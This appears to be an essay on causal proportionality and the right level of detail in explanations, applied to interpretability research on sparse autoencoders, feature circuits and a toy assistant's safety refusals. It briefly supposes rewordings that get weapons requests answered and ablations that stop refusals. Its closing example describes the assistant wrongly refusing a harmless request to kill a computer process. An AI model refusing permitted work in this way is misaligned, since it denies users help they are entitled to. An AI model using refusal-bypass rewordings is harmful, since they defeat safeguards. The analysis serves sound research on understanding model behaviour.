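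The rule that a variable's values must exclude one another applies to lists of causes. Socrates died after drinking hemlock, but eating it would also have killed him, so a critic may say that only "consuming hemlock" is proportional to his death. McDonald replies that Socrates could have done both, by eating a hemlock salad and drinking hemlock milk. Drinking and eating therefore belong to separate variables, and as long as Socrates eats no hemlock, whether he dies depends on whether he drinks it. Similarly, a tile can be red while someone tickles Sophie, so colour and tickling are separate variables and need not be combined.

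The rules don't help with the pigeon that pecks at red and green. A tile can't be both colours all over, so red and green are values of one variable. "Red or green" and "any other colour" cover every case without overlapping, and the pigeon pecks at all tiles of the first kind and none of the second. McDonald accepts a similar result for Socrates. If the jailer could afford hemlock leaves or hemlock milk but not both, the proportional cause would be consuming hemlock. Blanchard's argument doesn't help either, because changing the tile from red to green would not have stopped this pigeon from pecking.

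It is debatable how serious this problem is. Anyone who wants to stop the pigeon from pecking needs to know about both colours. But if the pigeon later forgets what it learned about green tiles, it may still peck at red ones, whereas someone who thought of "gred" as one cause would expect it to stop pecking at both.

The rule about exclusive values also has an odd consequence for requests. Each request to the toy assistant is of one kind, so "weapons" and "harassment" are values of one variable, and "harmful" can cover both. But a real user can ask for a threatening message that includes bomb-making instructions, so weapons and harassment would need separate variables, and "harmful" would count as a list. Yet whether two topics can occur in the same request has little to do with whether a model treats them alike.

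### When the cause really is a list

In *A good cause*, Sartorio (2024) builds on a 2006 paper to argue that some causes are lists. A runaway trolley is heading for a trapped victim. Switcher, who wants the victim to die, diverts it onto a side track, but the side track rejoins the main track and the victim dies anyway. Switcher changed only the trolley's route, and so seems not to have caused the death.

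Now suppose the main track is broken, so the trolley would derail on it. Just as Switcher diverts the trolley, another person, Reconnecter, repairs the main track. Neither knows about the other. With the repair, both routes lead to the victim, so Switcher again only chooses between them. Reconnecter repairs track that the trolley never uses. Neither seems to cause the death, yet the victim would live if neither acted.

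Sartorio concludes that the cause of the death was the fact that Switcher diverted the trolley or Reconnecter repaired the track. The cause can't be that both of them acted, because a combination can contribute only through its parts, and neither part contributed. This argument depends on the judgement that neither person's action was a cause of the death. Someone who thinks both actions were causes doesn't need an either-or cause.

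Sartorio uses the same idea to explain collective responsibility. In another example, a swimmer is too lazy to rescue a drowning child, while a stranger releases sharks that would have prevented any rescue. Neither made a difference alone, but surely somebody is to blame. On this account, people can be responsible for an outcome by being responsible for one of its causes. Here the cause is that the swimmer stayed ashore or the stranger released the sharks, and what each of them did was enough to make this true.

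Sartorio also objects to banning lists altogether. Failing to attempt a rescue amounts to eating an ice cream, reading a book, or doing any of the other things the swimmer could have done instead. A complete ban would therefore imply that failures to act never cause anything.

None of this supports citing lists in ordinary cases. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window and Suzy's arrives first, "Suzy or Billy threw a rock" is more proportional to the breakage, but Suzy's throw caused it. Sartorio recommends citing a list only when no simpler cause accounts for the effect, and admits she has no general test for when a simpler cause is good enough. When the toy assistant refuses a weapons request, it has a simpler cause to cite, that the request was about weapons. So if "harmful" is a list, the trolley case gives no reason to cite it instead.

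### Jade and prediction

A list of unrelated causes is also a poor basis for prediction. A category is projectible to the degree that what we learn from some of its members holds for the others. Jaegwon Kim's 1992 example is jade, a word that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemistry and structure. A geologist who measures the density of many pieces of jade, all of which happen to be jadeite, can't conclude that the next piece will have the same density, because it may be nephrite. Kim argued that if pain had a very different physical basis in each species, it would be like jade, and psychologists could not expect findings about pain in humans to hold for other animals.

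This argument threatens all the special sciences (those other than fundamental physics). One reply is that things can differ physically and still be alike in the respects that a science studies. Many different physical structures make things red, but red things affect eyes in similar ways. Rubenstein favours this reply, whereas Strevens looks for cohesion in the underlying physics and in the processes that lead from causes to effects.

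Roque Molina Marchese, in the journal Organon F (2024), replies that a varied category can still be a real kind if its members share a cluster of properties that reliably occur together. The members of a biological species vary, but the cluster is stable enough for biologists to study some members and predict what others will be like. Critics answer that such clusters may be stable only locally. Hunger might have one stable basis in dogs, another in humans and a third in molluscs, in which case it would be better to study three kinds of hunger than one.

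The replies show that physical variety alone doesn't make a category a list of unrelated causes. Whether a particular category is projectible, meaning that findings about some members support predictions about others, still depends on the facts and on what one wants to predict. Jadeite and nephrite are both tough stones, so a carver can apply some lessons from jadeite to nephrite, but a geologist can't infer nephrite's density from jadeite's.

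### "Harmful request" in the toy assistant

Adding "or the developer has told the assistant to refuse everything" to "harmful" would give a more general cause of the toy assistant's safety refusals. Cohesion and McDonald's rules both exclude this addition, because a developer's instruction is not a kind of request and could accompany any request. It is harder to tell whether the four kinds of harm belong together.

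The assistant's replies can't settle this, because they would be the same whether one internal feature led to all four kinds of refusal or four separate detectors each led to one. But only with the shared feature do the four kinds of request resemble one another in what leads to the refusal, and the two designs support different predictions:

| What a researcher does | One shared feature | Four separate detectors |
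|---|---|---|
| Ablates the component behind weapons refusals | All four kinds of safety refusal stop | Only weapons refusals stop |
| Finds a rewording that gets a weapons request answered | The rewording may well work for fraud | Nothing follows about fraud |
| Tries a new kind of harm, such as poaching | The assistant may refuse | The assistant answers |

So "harmful request" is one cause if the requests it covers lead to refusal in a similar way and findings about some of them hold for the rest. It is a list of causes if each kind of request leads to refusal in its own way and can change without the others. A defender of the broad cause could follow Rubenstein and argue that the internal details don't matter as long as the four kinds behave alike. That is right in principle, but if each kind has a separate detector, further training could make them behave differently, for example by removing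 one kind of refusal and leaving the other three.

Real networks may lie between the two designs. Four detectors might feed into one shared stage that produces the refusal. Ablating that stage would stop every safety refusal, but this would show only that the refusals share a last step, not that the model treats the four kinds of request as one kind. Or the name might cover two causes, as "jade" covers two minerals, with one feature for harm to other people and another for self-harm.

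A list of unrelated causes can still be useful. If a developer asks which requests the assistant refuses, rather than why it refused a particular one, "weapons, fraud, harassment and self-harm" is a good answer. If the assistant has a separate detector for each of these four harms, the list is better than "harmful requests", which would lead people to expect refusals of harms that no detector covers.

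## The view that explanations should use finer features found inside the network

A researcher has to look inside the toy assistant to find out whether it has one shared harm feature or four separate detectors. Many interpretability researchers conclude from cases like this that explaining a behaviour means describing the parts that produce it, and that these parts are often finer than the categories people would think of beforehand.

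In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) defend this view against two other approaches. Some researchers explain a behaviour by components built into the network, such as single neurons or attention heads (which move information between words). Most of these components do several unrelated jobs, so naming one explains little. Other researchers fit a direction to a chosen property, such as harmfulness. This finds only what the researcher already had in mind, and language models do many things that nobody anticipated.

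### Finding the parts that matter

Marks and colleagues use the latents of sparse autoencoders as their parts. They treat each latent as a step in the model's computation and keep an error term for whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so that nothing goes missing. Then they measure how much each latent matters for one contrast. Suppose the model reads "The teacher", and its score is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The effect of a latent is

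effect = score on "The teacher" with the latent set to its value on "The teachers" − score on "The teacher"

A latent that tracks whether the noun is plural will have a large effect. There are too many latents to change one at a time, so the researchers estimate all the effects together from how fast the score changes with each latent's value. The latents and error terms with large effects, and the connections between them, make up a sparse feature circuit.

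A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives when everything outside the circuit is replaced with average values. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, a circuit of about 100 items accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 items and 50,000 neurons. This comparison makes the latents look better than they are, because the circuits also contain error terms, each of which counts as one item but is a whole list of numbers. The circuits small enough to read by hand, with 86 items for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, or about a fifth of the model's performance.

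In a sentence such as "The girl that the teacher sees has", some latents detect that "girl" is singular and promote singular verbs. Others detect the end of the clause "that the teacher sees", and the model uses them to carry the subject's number forward to the verb.

Marks and colleagues also sorted a large body of text automatically into thousands of narrow behaviours and built a circuit for each. In one group, Pythia continued numbered sequences using both general latents for what comes next in an order and several narrow ones that recognise a repeated pattern, such as "Step 3" followed later by "Step", and copy the 3, although it had appeared to use a single mechanism. In another group, the model predicted the word "to" before a verb by two different routes. Critics of broad causes worry about cases like these, where a behaviour has one natural description but more than one mechanism,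 and nobody would have noticed this from the outputs.

### Removing a bias from a classifier

Some practical evidence also supports the view. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers on top of the two models to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could succeed by using gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

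The circuit for the Pythia classifier contained 67 latents, and the one for Gemma contained 46. The researchers looked at the texts on which each latent was most active and judged that 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents were unrelated to the profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women. The researchers ablated the unrelated latents and then retrained the classifiers on the same biased data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the balanced test data, where the worst group is the one of the four on which the classifier was least accurate.

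| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| After removing random latents | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| After removing latents judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

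After retraining, the repaired classifiers did about as well as classifiers that never had the bias. Removing neurons worked much less well, even when the researchers chose the neurons using the balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was then 41.5% for Pythia and 5.6% for Gemma, because the neurons that carried information about gender also helped to identify the profession.

The experiment is good evidence that latents separate things that neurons mix together, and that people can act on what they find. It is weaker evidence that the finest description gives the best explanation. The original classifier's reliance on gender, rather than on these 55 latents, explains why it mistook male nurses for professors. The researchers needed the latents to find and remove the cause, but they chose which to remove by asking a coarse question about all of them. A rival method that starts from a list of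 named concepts also reduced the bias substantially, with worst-group accuracies of 67.7% and 86.7%.

### How much detail a mechanism needs

Philosophers call an explanation of this kind mechanistic. A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose interactions bring about the behaviour to be explained. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, notes that supporters of mechanistic explanation reject explanations that only connect inputs with outputs, because these treat the system as a closed box. "The model refused because the request was harmful" only connects an input with an output, while "The model refused because its harmful-request feature was active" at least mentions a part.

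Franklin-Hall argues that this leaves open which parts to mention. A neuron releases chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. Textbooks explain this by describing channels that open in the cell's membrane and let charged particles in. One could also divide the neuron into four equal chunks and say that a change in the first causes a change in the second, and so on to the end. That account is true, causal, and leads from the input to the output, but no biologist would accept it.

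The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for genuine parts: changing the part can change what the whole does, and making the whole do something can change what the part does. Franklin-Hall points out that each quarter of a neuron passes this test. Changing the state of any quarter can make the neuron release its signals, and stimulating the neuron changes the state of every quarter. Ablation has the same weakness. If refusals stop when a researcher ablates a group of latents, the group matters for refusal, but ablating many arbitrary chunks of the network would also stop refusals.

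Many philosophers of mechanism recommend describing the parts one step below the behaviour and stopping there, which raises a similar difficulty. If describing a system's parts improves an explanation, describing the parts of those parts should improve it further, down to the atoms or, in a language model, the individual multiplications. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies believing that more details are always better. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists leave out details for good practical reasons.

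This reply defends short explanations because they are convenient. Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance gives a stronger reason to stop at harmfulness. By that standard, researchers should use finer features only if those features change the model's response while harmfulness stays the same.

### What the size of a dictionary decides

Biologists already have a list of parts, such as membranes and channels, but interpretability researchers have to make their own. How they train a sparse autoencoder therefore affects the level of detail they find.

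An autoencoder has two stages. The first turns a model's activations into a value for each latent in the dictionary, and most of these values are zero. The second multiplies each latent's direction by its value and adds the results to rebuild the activations. Researchers train both stages together to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × penalty on active latents

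The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The penalty is usually the sum of the latents' values, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. Some designs instead allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once. Without either constraint, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations from a mixture of thousands of latents, none of which would mean anything to a person.

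The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 latents. As the dictionary grew, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. The larger dictionaries could describe the same activations with more specific latents because there were many more to choose from.

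A general latent in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of punctuation. A small dictionary may have one latent that is active on every punctuation mark, while a larger one can have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the larger dictionary also kept the general latent, two latents would be active on every comma, and the sparsity penalty would be higher. So training tends to remove the general latent and build "punctuation" into the direction of each specific latent.

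Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A researcher might reasonably want either the pair or a single latent for both. Splitting becomes misleading when researchers treat it as a fact about the model. If "harmful request" splits into latents for weapons, fraud, harassment and self-harm, a researcher may conclude that the model has four separate detectors. But the same split could occur in a model with one shared harm feature, because the dictionary had room for four latents and using four incurred a smaller penalty than using five.

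### A general latent with gaps

A general latent can also remain but stop responding to some of the cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because a more specific latent takes over those cases.

Suppose 30% of the requests to a model are harmful but not about weapons, 20% are about weapons, all of them harmful, and the rest are harmless. The model represents "harmful" and "about weapons" as two directions at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when present. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. Another has a harm latent and a merged latent whose direction combines weapons and harm.

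| Request | Share | Active latents with separate features | Active latents with a merged pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, not about weapons | 30% | Harm | Harm |
| About weapons | 20% | Harm, weapons | Weapons-and-harm |
| Harmless | 50% | None | None |
| Average number active | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but the merged one activates fewer latents on average. It also has a lower penalty if the penalty is the sum of the latents' values. When every direction has length 1, the merged latent needs a value of √2, or about 1.41, to replace two latents with a value of 1 each. The average penalty is then 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.58, compared with 0.7 for the other dictionary. Training therefore favours the merged dictionary, in which the harm latent is inactive on every weapons request.

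Absorption makes it false to say "The model refused the weapons request because its harm latent was active", since the latent was silent even though the model represented the request as harmful. The latent also looks like a weaker cause than harmfulness. If the model refuses all harmful requests and no others, harmfulness has a contrast of 1, but the harm latent has a contrast of only 0.71, because the model still refuses 2 in 7 of the requests on which the latent is silent. And if a researcher ablates the harm latent, the model will still refuse weapons requests, so weapons refusals can seem to have a separate cause from other refusals of harmful requests.

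Researchers are unlikely to notice the gap by reading the texts that activate the latent most, since all of them will be harmful requests. They have to collect harmful requests independently and look for the ones that don't activate the latent.

Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that ask for a word's first letter. One latent was active on most words starting with "s" but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the activations that best identifies words starting with "s". The "short" latent's component along this direction was only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When the researchers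 first removed the component along the probe's direction, ablating the rest of the latent had no significant effect.

They found absorption in every one of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested on a language model. It was more common with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that the usual penalties favour dictionaries with splitting and absorption over the correct dictionary when both reconstruct equally well. So a better-trained autoencoder of the same kind would not solve the problem.

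### The search for basic units

Some dictionary, perhaps a very large one, might still contain the network's real building blocks. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical and require the set to be unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They designed one experiment to test completeness and another to test whether latents are atomic.

In the first, which they call stitching, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary usually improved it, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure". Most of the others made the reconstruction worse when added,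 because they duplicated information already there, but they could replace the similar latents in the smaller dictionary. A larger dictionary therefore contains both features that the smaller ones lack and finer versions of features they already have.

Larger dictionaries can also merge separate features into one latent. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a single "blue square" latent over separate latents for "blue" and "square".

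To look for combinations like this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a dictionary. It approximated each direction with about four items from a list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into items for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The items explained 55% of the variation in the directions. Given the descriptions of a latent's items, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The items resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on the network's activations.

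These results are strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as the list of the network's real parts, but they don't show that the smaller items are the real parts. The smaller items left almost half of the variation unexplained, and later layers can respond to a direction as a unit even if it is a sum of others. For example, a model may well need to treat Einstein as one person rather than as a famous German scientist whose name starts with E.

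### Dictionaries with several levels

Each size of dictionary misses something, so one remedy is to learn several levels of detail together. Bussmann and colleagues do this with a Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls. They arrange 65,536 latents in a fixed order and train the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activations on their own, as well as the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five.

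Matryoshka autoencoders remove the incentive for absorption, in which a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder's latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once the dictionary was large enough to have a latent for that name. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the early latents have to reconstruct the activations for "Lily" without the later, more specific ones, so the general latent keeps responding to the name.

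On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. It needed one latent for each first letter, while the standard one needed three. It was also better at isolating a single concept for removal, but it explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

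Jin and colleagues tried to keep the better reconstruction by adding a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. The penalty for each latent is the square root of the sum of its squared values across the batch. In a batch of ten requests with the proportions in the table above, the separate latents have a total penalty of √5 + √2 = 3.65 and the merged pair has √3 + √4 = 3.73, so the correct dictionary now has the lower penalty. The penalty applies only to latents with similar directions, since otherwise it would also merge unrelated ones. It reduced splitting and absorption without making the reconstruction worse, though the Matryoshka design still had less of both. The guarantee that it discourages absorption depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked.

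Neither method records which specific latent belongs under which general one. Researchers usually work this out afterwards by checking whether the general latent is active whenever the specific one is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this check can wrongly pair latents as parent and child. One latent was mainly active on words for time, such as "today" and "morning", but it was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties counted as its child. Another was active on 20% of all words, with no clear meaning uniting them, so almost any latent could pass as a special case of it.

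In their tree-structured autoencoder, each specific latent has an assigned parent and can be active only when the parent is. They train it so that the parent's direction also helps reconstruct the activations for the child's concept. This is meant to exclude families like the one that joined "morning" with "Democrat". In tests on GPT-2 small, the autoencoder found many more pairs that met both conditions than the Matryoshka design did. It also reconstructed the activations better, with similar rates of absorption and splitting. But many of its latents were never active, and some pairs still failed the second condition.

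### Whether the network has a privileged level

The improvements support the idea that general and specific features can exist side by side in one network, but they don't single out one level of detail. The researcher still chooses how many levels there are, how large each one is and how many latents may be active. High scores don't show which choices are right either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that researchers rarely know a trained network's true features, and that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

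Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for one true decomposition. Biologists describe a neuron's firing as a single event when they study a brain circuit and as the opening and closing of channels when they study the cell, and both describe real mechanisms. On this view, splitting is a problem only if we assume there is one correct set of parts.

That seems right about splitting, but absorption is different. The latent for words starting with "s" failed to activate on "short", and this was an error because the network used the "starts with S" direction to name the first letter of that word too. So experiments on the network can settle some questions about detail. Once a researcher has chosen which behaviour to explain, experiments can show whether a general direction contributes to it in all cases or only some, and whether any finer features also make a difference.

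The answers can favour either a coarse feature or a fine one. Suppose the weapons latent affects refusal only through the part of its direction that it shares with the fraud and harassment latents. Then the shared harmfulness feature explains why the model refused, and "weapons" is extra detail. If each latent instead affects refusal through a different direction, the finer explanation is better. A researcher can't tell which is true by looking only at the latents of one dictionary.

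## The view that the right level of detail depends on the purpose

Researchers can sensibly choose different dictionary sizes for a sparse autoencoder depending on the task. Pluralists think the same is true of explanations in general, so that no level of detail is best in itself and a good explanation has whatever detail helps the person who asked for it.

### Simpler causes that predict slightly worse

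Suppose that smoking 20 Marlboros a day for ten years carries a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking 20 cigarettes of another brand. Lung cancer then depends a little on the brand, so Woodward's version of proportionality favours a cause that mentions it. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher David Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo object that people rightly ignore such differences. Someone who wants to avoid lung cancer should not smoke any brand, so "smoking causes lung cancer" is all they need to know. Kinney and Lombrozo call such a description lossy because it is simpler than the detailed one but predicts the effect slightly less well.

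They suggest asking how much a person would pay for the extra detail. Someone trying to prevent cancer might pay to learn whether a patient smokes, but nothing more to learn the brand. The brand gives information about the effect, but that information has no value to this person.

Woodward replied in the comments on The Brains Blog that his own examples, such as the pressure of a gas, were different because the simpler description loses almost nothing. But he agrees that people often face real trade-offs. Some are between different aims of causal reasoning; for example, a claim about smoking in general applies to more people than a claim about Marlboros. Others arise because gathering and remembering information takes limited resources.

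Woodward doubts that there is one correct way to make these trade-offs. He adds that saying people maximise some measure of what they value doesn't help much unless someone can specify the measure. Likewise, saying that the right level of detail depends on the purpose is uninformative until we know what the purpose is and how leaving out a detail would affect it.

### How people trade information for simplicity

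Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, make the trade-off precise and test it in six experiments with 2,364 participants. They start with the information, in bits, that a cause carries about its effect:

information lost = information in the detailed cause − information in the coarse cause

In the first experiment, 450 adults read about invented studies, such as one on the wings of a fictional insect. In that study, 70% of larvae raised in a warm, dry tank developed blue wings, compared with 1% of those in cold tanks. The percentage given for warm, humid tanks differed between groups of participants. Everyone then rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include certain claims in a summary, including that a warm tank causes blue wings and that a warm, humid tank does.

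| Blue wings in warm, humid tanks | Information lost by ignoring humidity | Claim with the higher average rating | People who rated "warm" above "warm, humid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 bits | "Warm" | 36% |
| 85% | 0.01 bits | No significant difference | 21% |
| 98% | 0.06 bits | "Warm, humid" | 10% |

A second experiment, in which 483 people rated the broad claim before seeing the narrower ones, had similar results. People therefore liked the simpler claim best when it lost nothing, and liked it less as the loss grew. But the preference was mild, since most people did not rate the broad claim strictly higher even when humidity made no difference.

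The third experiment compared this account with Lien and Cheng's, in which people choose the cause with the largest contrast. In two sets of data, ignoring detail lost no information. The broad claim's advantage in contrast was 0.23 in one and 0.09 in the other, but people preferred it to about the same degree in both. In a third set, the advantage was again 0.09 but the broad claim lost 0.06 bits of information, and people preferred the narrower claim. So the ratings tracked the information lost rather than the contrast.

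In their fourth experiment, Kinney and Lombrozo varied the participants' goal. Some of the 372 participants had to choose headache medicines for a pharmacy. Type-1 Reptol helped 85% or 98% of patients, Type-2 Reptol helped 70%, and another ingredient, Psylo, helped 1%. The manager wanted to stock every medicine that helped at least 50% of patients or, for other participants, at least 80%. At the 50% threshold, both types of Reptol qualified, and participants rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the same claim about Type-1 Reptol. At the 80% threshold, only Type-1 qualified, and participants preferred the claim about Type-1. More than half of the people recruited failed the comprehension checks, but the results were similar overall when they were included. In the fifth experiment, 400 people summarised such data in their own words, and they also made finer distinctions when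 their decision required them.

The measure behind these two experiments is the value of the lost information:

value of lost information = expected payoff when choosing with the detailed description − expected payoff when choosing with the coarse one

It is zero if the extra detail would never change the person's best choice, as with the type of Reptol at the 50% threshold.

In the last experiment, 202 people playing a role-playing game each bought one of two note cards about the strength of five remedies. One card cost 100 gold coins and read "Mushrooms are stronger than flowers". The other ranked all five remedies and cost either 100 or 120 coins. When the prices were equal, a large majority bought the ranking. When the ranking cost more, many chose the simpler card, especially if the mushrooms were all about equally strong. Another version of the experiment confirmed the effect of price,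 but not the effect of how much information the simpler card left out.

People in the pharmacy case choose well, because someone who ignores the type of Reptol at the 50% threshold stocks exactly the right medicines. The results alone don't establish this, since they only show how people choose.

### Explanations as messages

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, treat an explanation as something one person tells another. The listener has in mind several causal models, or possible accounts of what depends on what. "It happened because of X" is true only in the models where X is a cause of what happened, so the listener can rule out the others. The speaker chooses a message by weighing how good a decision it will lead the listener to make against the effort of saying and understanding it, which is usually greater for longer messages. The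 listener also considers why the speaker chose this message over the alternatives. An explanation is good to the extent that the listener does better with it than without it.

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. A neighbour deciding whether to replace a thatched roof asks why the fire happened. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are equally informative, since each rules out one of the neighbour's four causal models, but only the first helps the neighbour decide about the roof.

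The same method explains why "red" is a better answer than "scarlet" when Bob sees a pigeon peck at a scarlet target and asks Alice why. Bob wants to buy more targets, and he succeeds only if he buys exactly the colours that the pigeon pecks at. The possible colours are scarlet, crimson and blue. Bob knows that the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not whether it pecks at crimson or blue, which leaves four equally likely models of its behaviour. In fact the pigeon pecks at both reds, scarlet and crimson.

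| Alice's message | Colours the pigeon may peck at if the message is true | Bob's chance of buying correctly if he takes it literally |
|---|---|---|
| "Because it is scarlet" | Any of the four possibilities | 1/4 |
| "Because it is red" | Scarlet and crimson, or all three | 1/2 |
| "Because it is scarlet or blue" | Scarlet and blue, or all three | 0 |
| "Because it is coloured" | All three | 0 |

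(Harding and colleagues' own list for "scarlet" omits the combination of scarlet and blue. This looks like a slip, and it doesn't change the result.)

Taken literally, "red" is already the most useful message, but it doesn't tell Bob whether the pigeon also pecks at blue. Bob can work this out by considering what else Alice could have said. If the pigeon pecked at all three colours, Alice would have said "coloured", which describes that case exactly. So he concludes that it pecks only at scarlet and crimson, and his chance of buying correctly rises from 1/4 to 1. If Alice had said "scarlet", which is also true, he would have concluded in the same way that the pigeon pecks at nothing else. He would then have bought the wrong targets and been worse off than with no answer.

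The effort needed to say a message affects what the listener can infer from it. English has no single word for "scarlet or blue". If the phrase took enough effort to say, Alice would say "scarlet" even about a pigeon that pecked at both, and Bob could no longer exclude blue. Similarly, a researcher who wants a short label for a feature may choose "harmful" whether the accurate description is "harmful" or "about weapons or fraud, or containing a violent word", and readers can't tell which from the label.

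"Red" is the better explanation only because of what Bob wants to do. If he wanted to know whether to buy another scarlet target, "scarlet" would be just as useful. Often the speaker doesn't know the listener's plans. For these cases, Harding and colleagues imagine a game in which the listener picks one factor to change and scores if the change alters the outcome. The listener plays under many possible circumstances, so the best explanations cite factors that make a difference in most of them.

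### Virtues that conflict

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list the qualities that make an explanation of a neural network good. They require an explanation to concern the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. They then rank the explanations that meet all four conditions by virtues drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science.

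| Virtue | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Makes the data already collected probable |
| Precision | Makes definite predictions that exclude many outcomes |
| Prior probability | Fits with background knowledge |
| Descriptiveness and power | Accounts for observations one at a time, for actual data (descriptiveness) and for data in general (power) |
| Co-explanation and unification | Accounts for observations jointly, beyond what it does for each alone, again for actual data and for data in general |
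| Consistency | Contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | Uses few entities, or has a short description |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts data that nobody had when devising it |
| Falsifiability | Makes testable predictions |
| Being hard to vary | Has the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among similar explanations |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles about neural networks |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations.

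They apply the list to existing methods and find gaps in each. Grouping a model's inputs into clusters gives a simple, testable summary but no causal chain. Sparse autoencoders do better, and one dictionary covers all the activations at a layer. But some latents hardly affect the rest of the computation, so changing their values would not make the explanation less accurate about the model's behaviour. Researchers also enlarge dictionaries without a clear reason, which makes the explanations easy to vary. Circuits are accurate and testable, but researchers usually study them one task at a time, with no general laws about which circuits to expect.

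Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, in which researchers turn an explanation of a model into a mathematical proof that the model meets a certain standard of performance. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. In 2025 nobody knew how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

The virtues can conflict, since a more accurate explanation is often less simple. A circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, respond as the model does when researchers remove parts, and contain nothing unnecessary, but it can't always do all three. A proof that checks every possible input gives a tight guarantee but takes an enormous amount of computation. Simplicity can also be measured in different ways. Standard sparse autoencoders keep the number of active latents small, while another design minimises the length of the description in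 bits, which avoids some of the unwanted splitting of latents.

The proposed remedy is to look for explanations that can't be made more accurate without becoming less simple, or simpler without becoming less accurate. There are usually many such explanations, from very coarse to very fine, and the list of virtues doesn't determine which to pick, but a purpose can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not put it this way, since they value the virtues as signs that an explanation is true, regardless of how anyone wants to use it.

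### Three people ask about one refusal

Suppose the toy assistant develops a fault and refuses, on safety grounds, to tell a user how to kill a stalled computer process. A detector for violent words responds to "kill" and activates the harmful-request feature, which produces the refusal. Three people want to know why the assistant refused.

| Who asks | What they have to decide | An explanation that is enough |
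|---|---|---|
| The user | Whether to rephrase the question | The word "kill" made it look harmful |
| A developer | What to change so that harmless requests get answers | A detector for violent words activates the feature behind all safety refusals |
| An auditor | What to expect from requests nobody has tried | The assistant refuses harmful requests of these kinds, and also most harmless ones with violent words |

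For the user, "the assistant treated the request as harmful" is true but too coarse, because it doesn't show whether rewording would help. Once they know which word caused this, they can ask how to "stop" the process instead. Knowing more about the inside of the network wouldn't change what they do.

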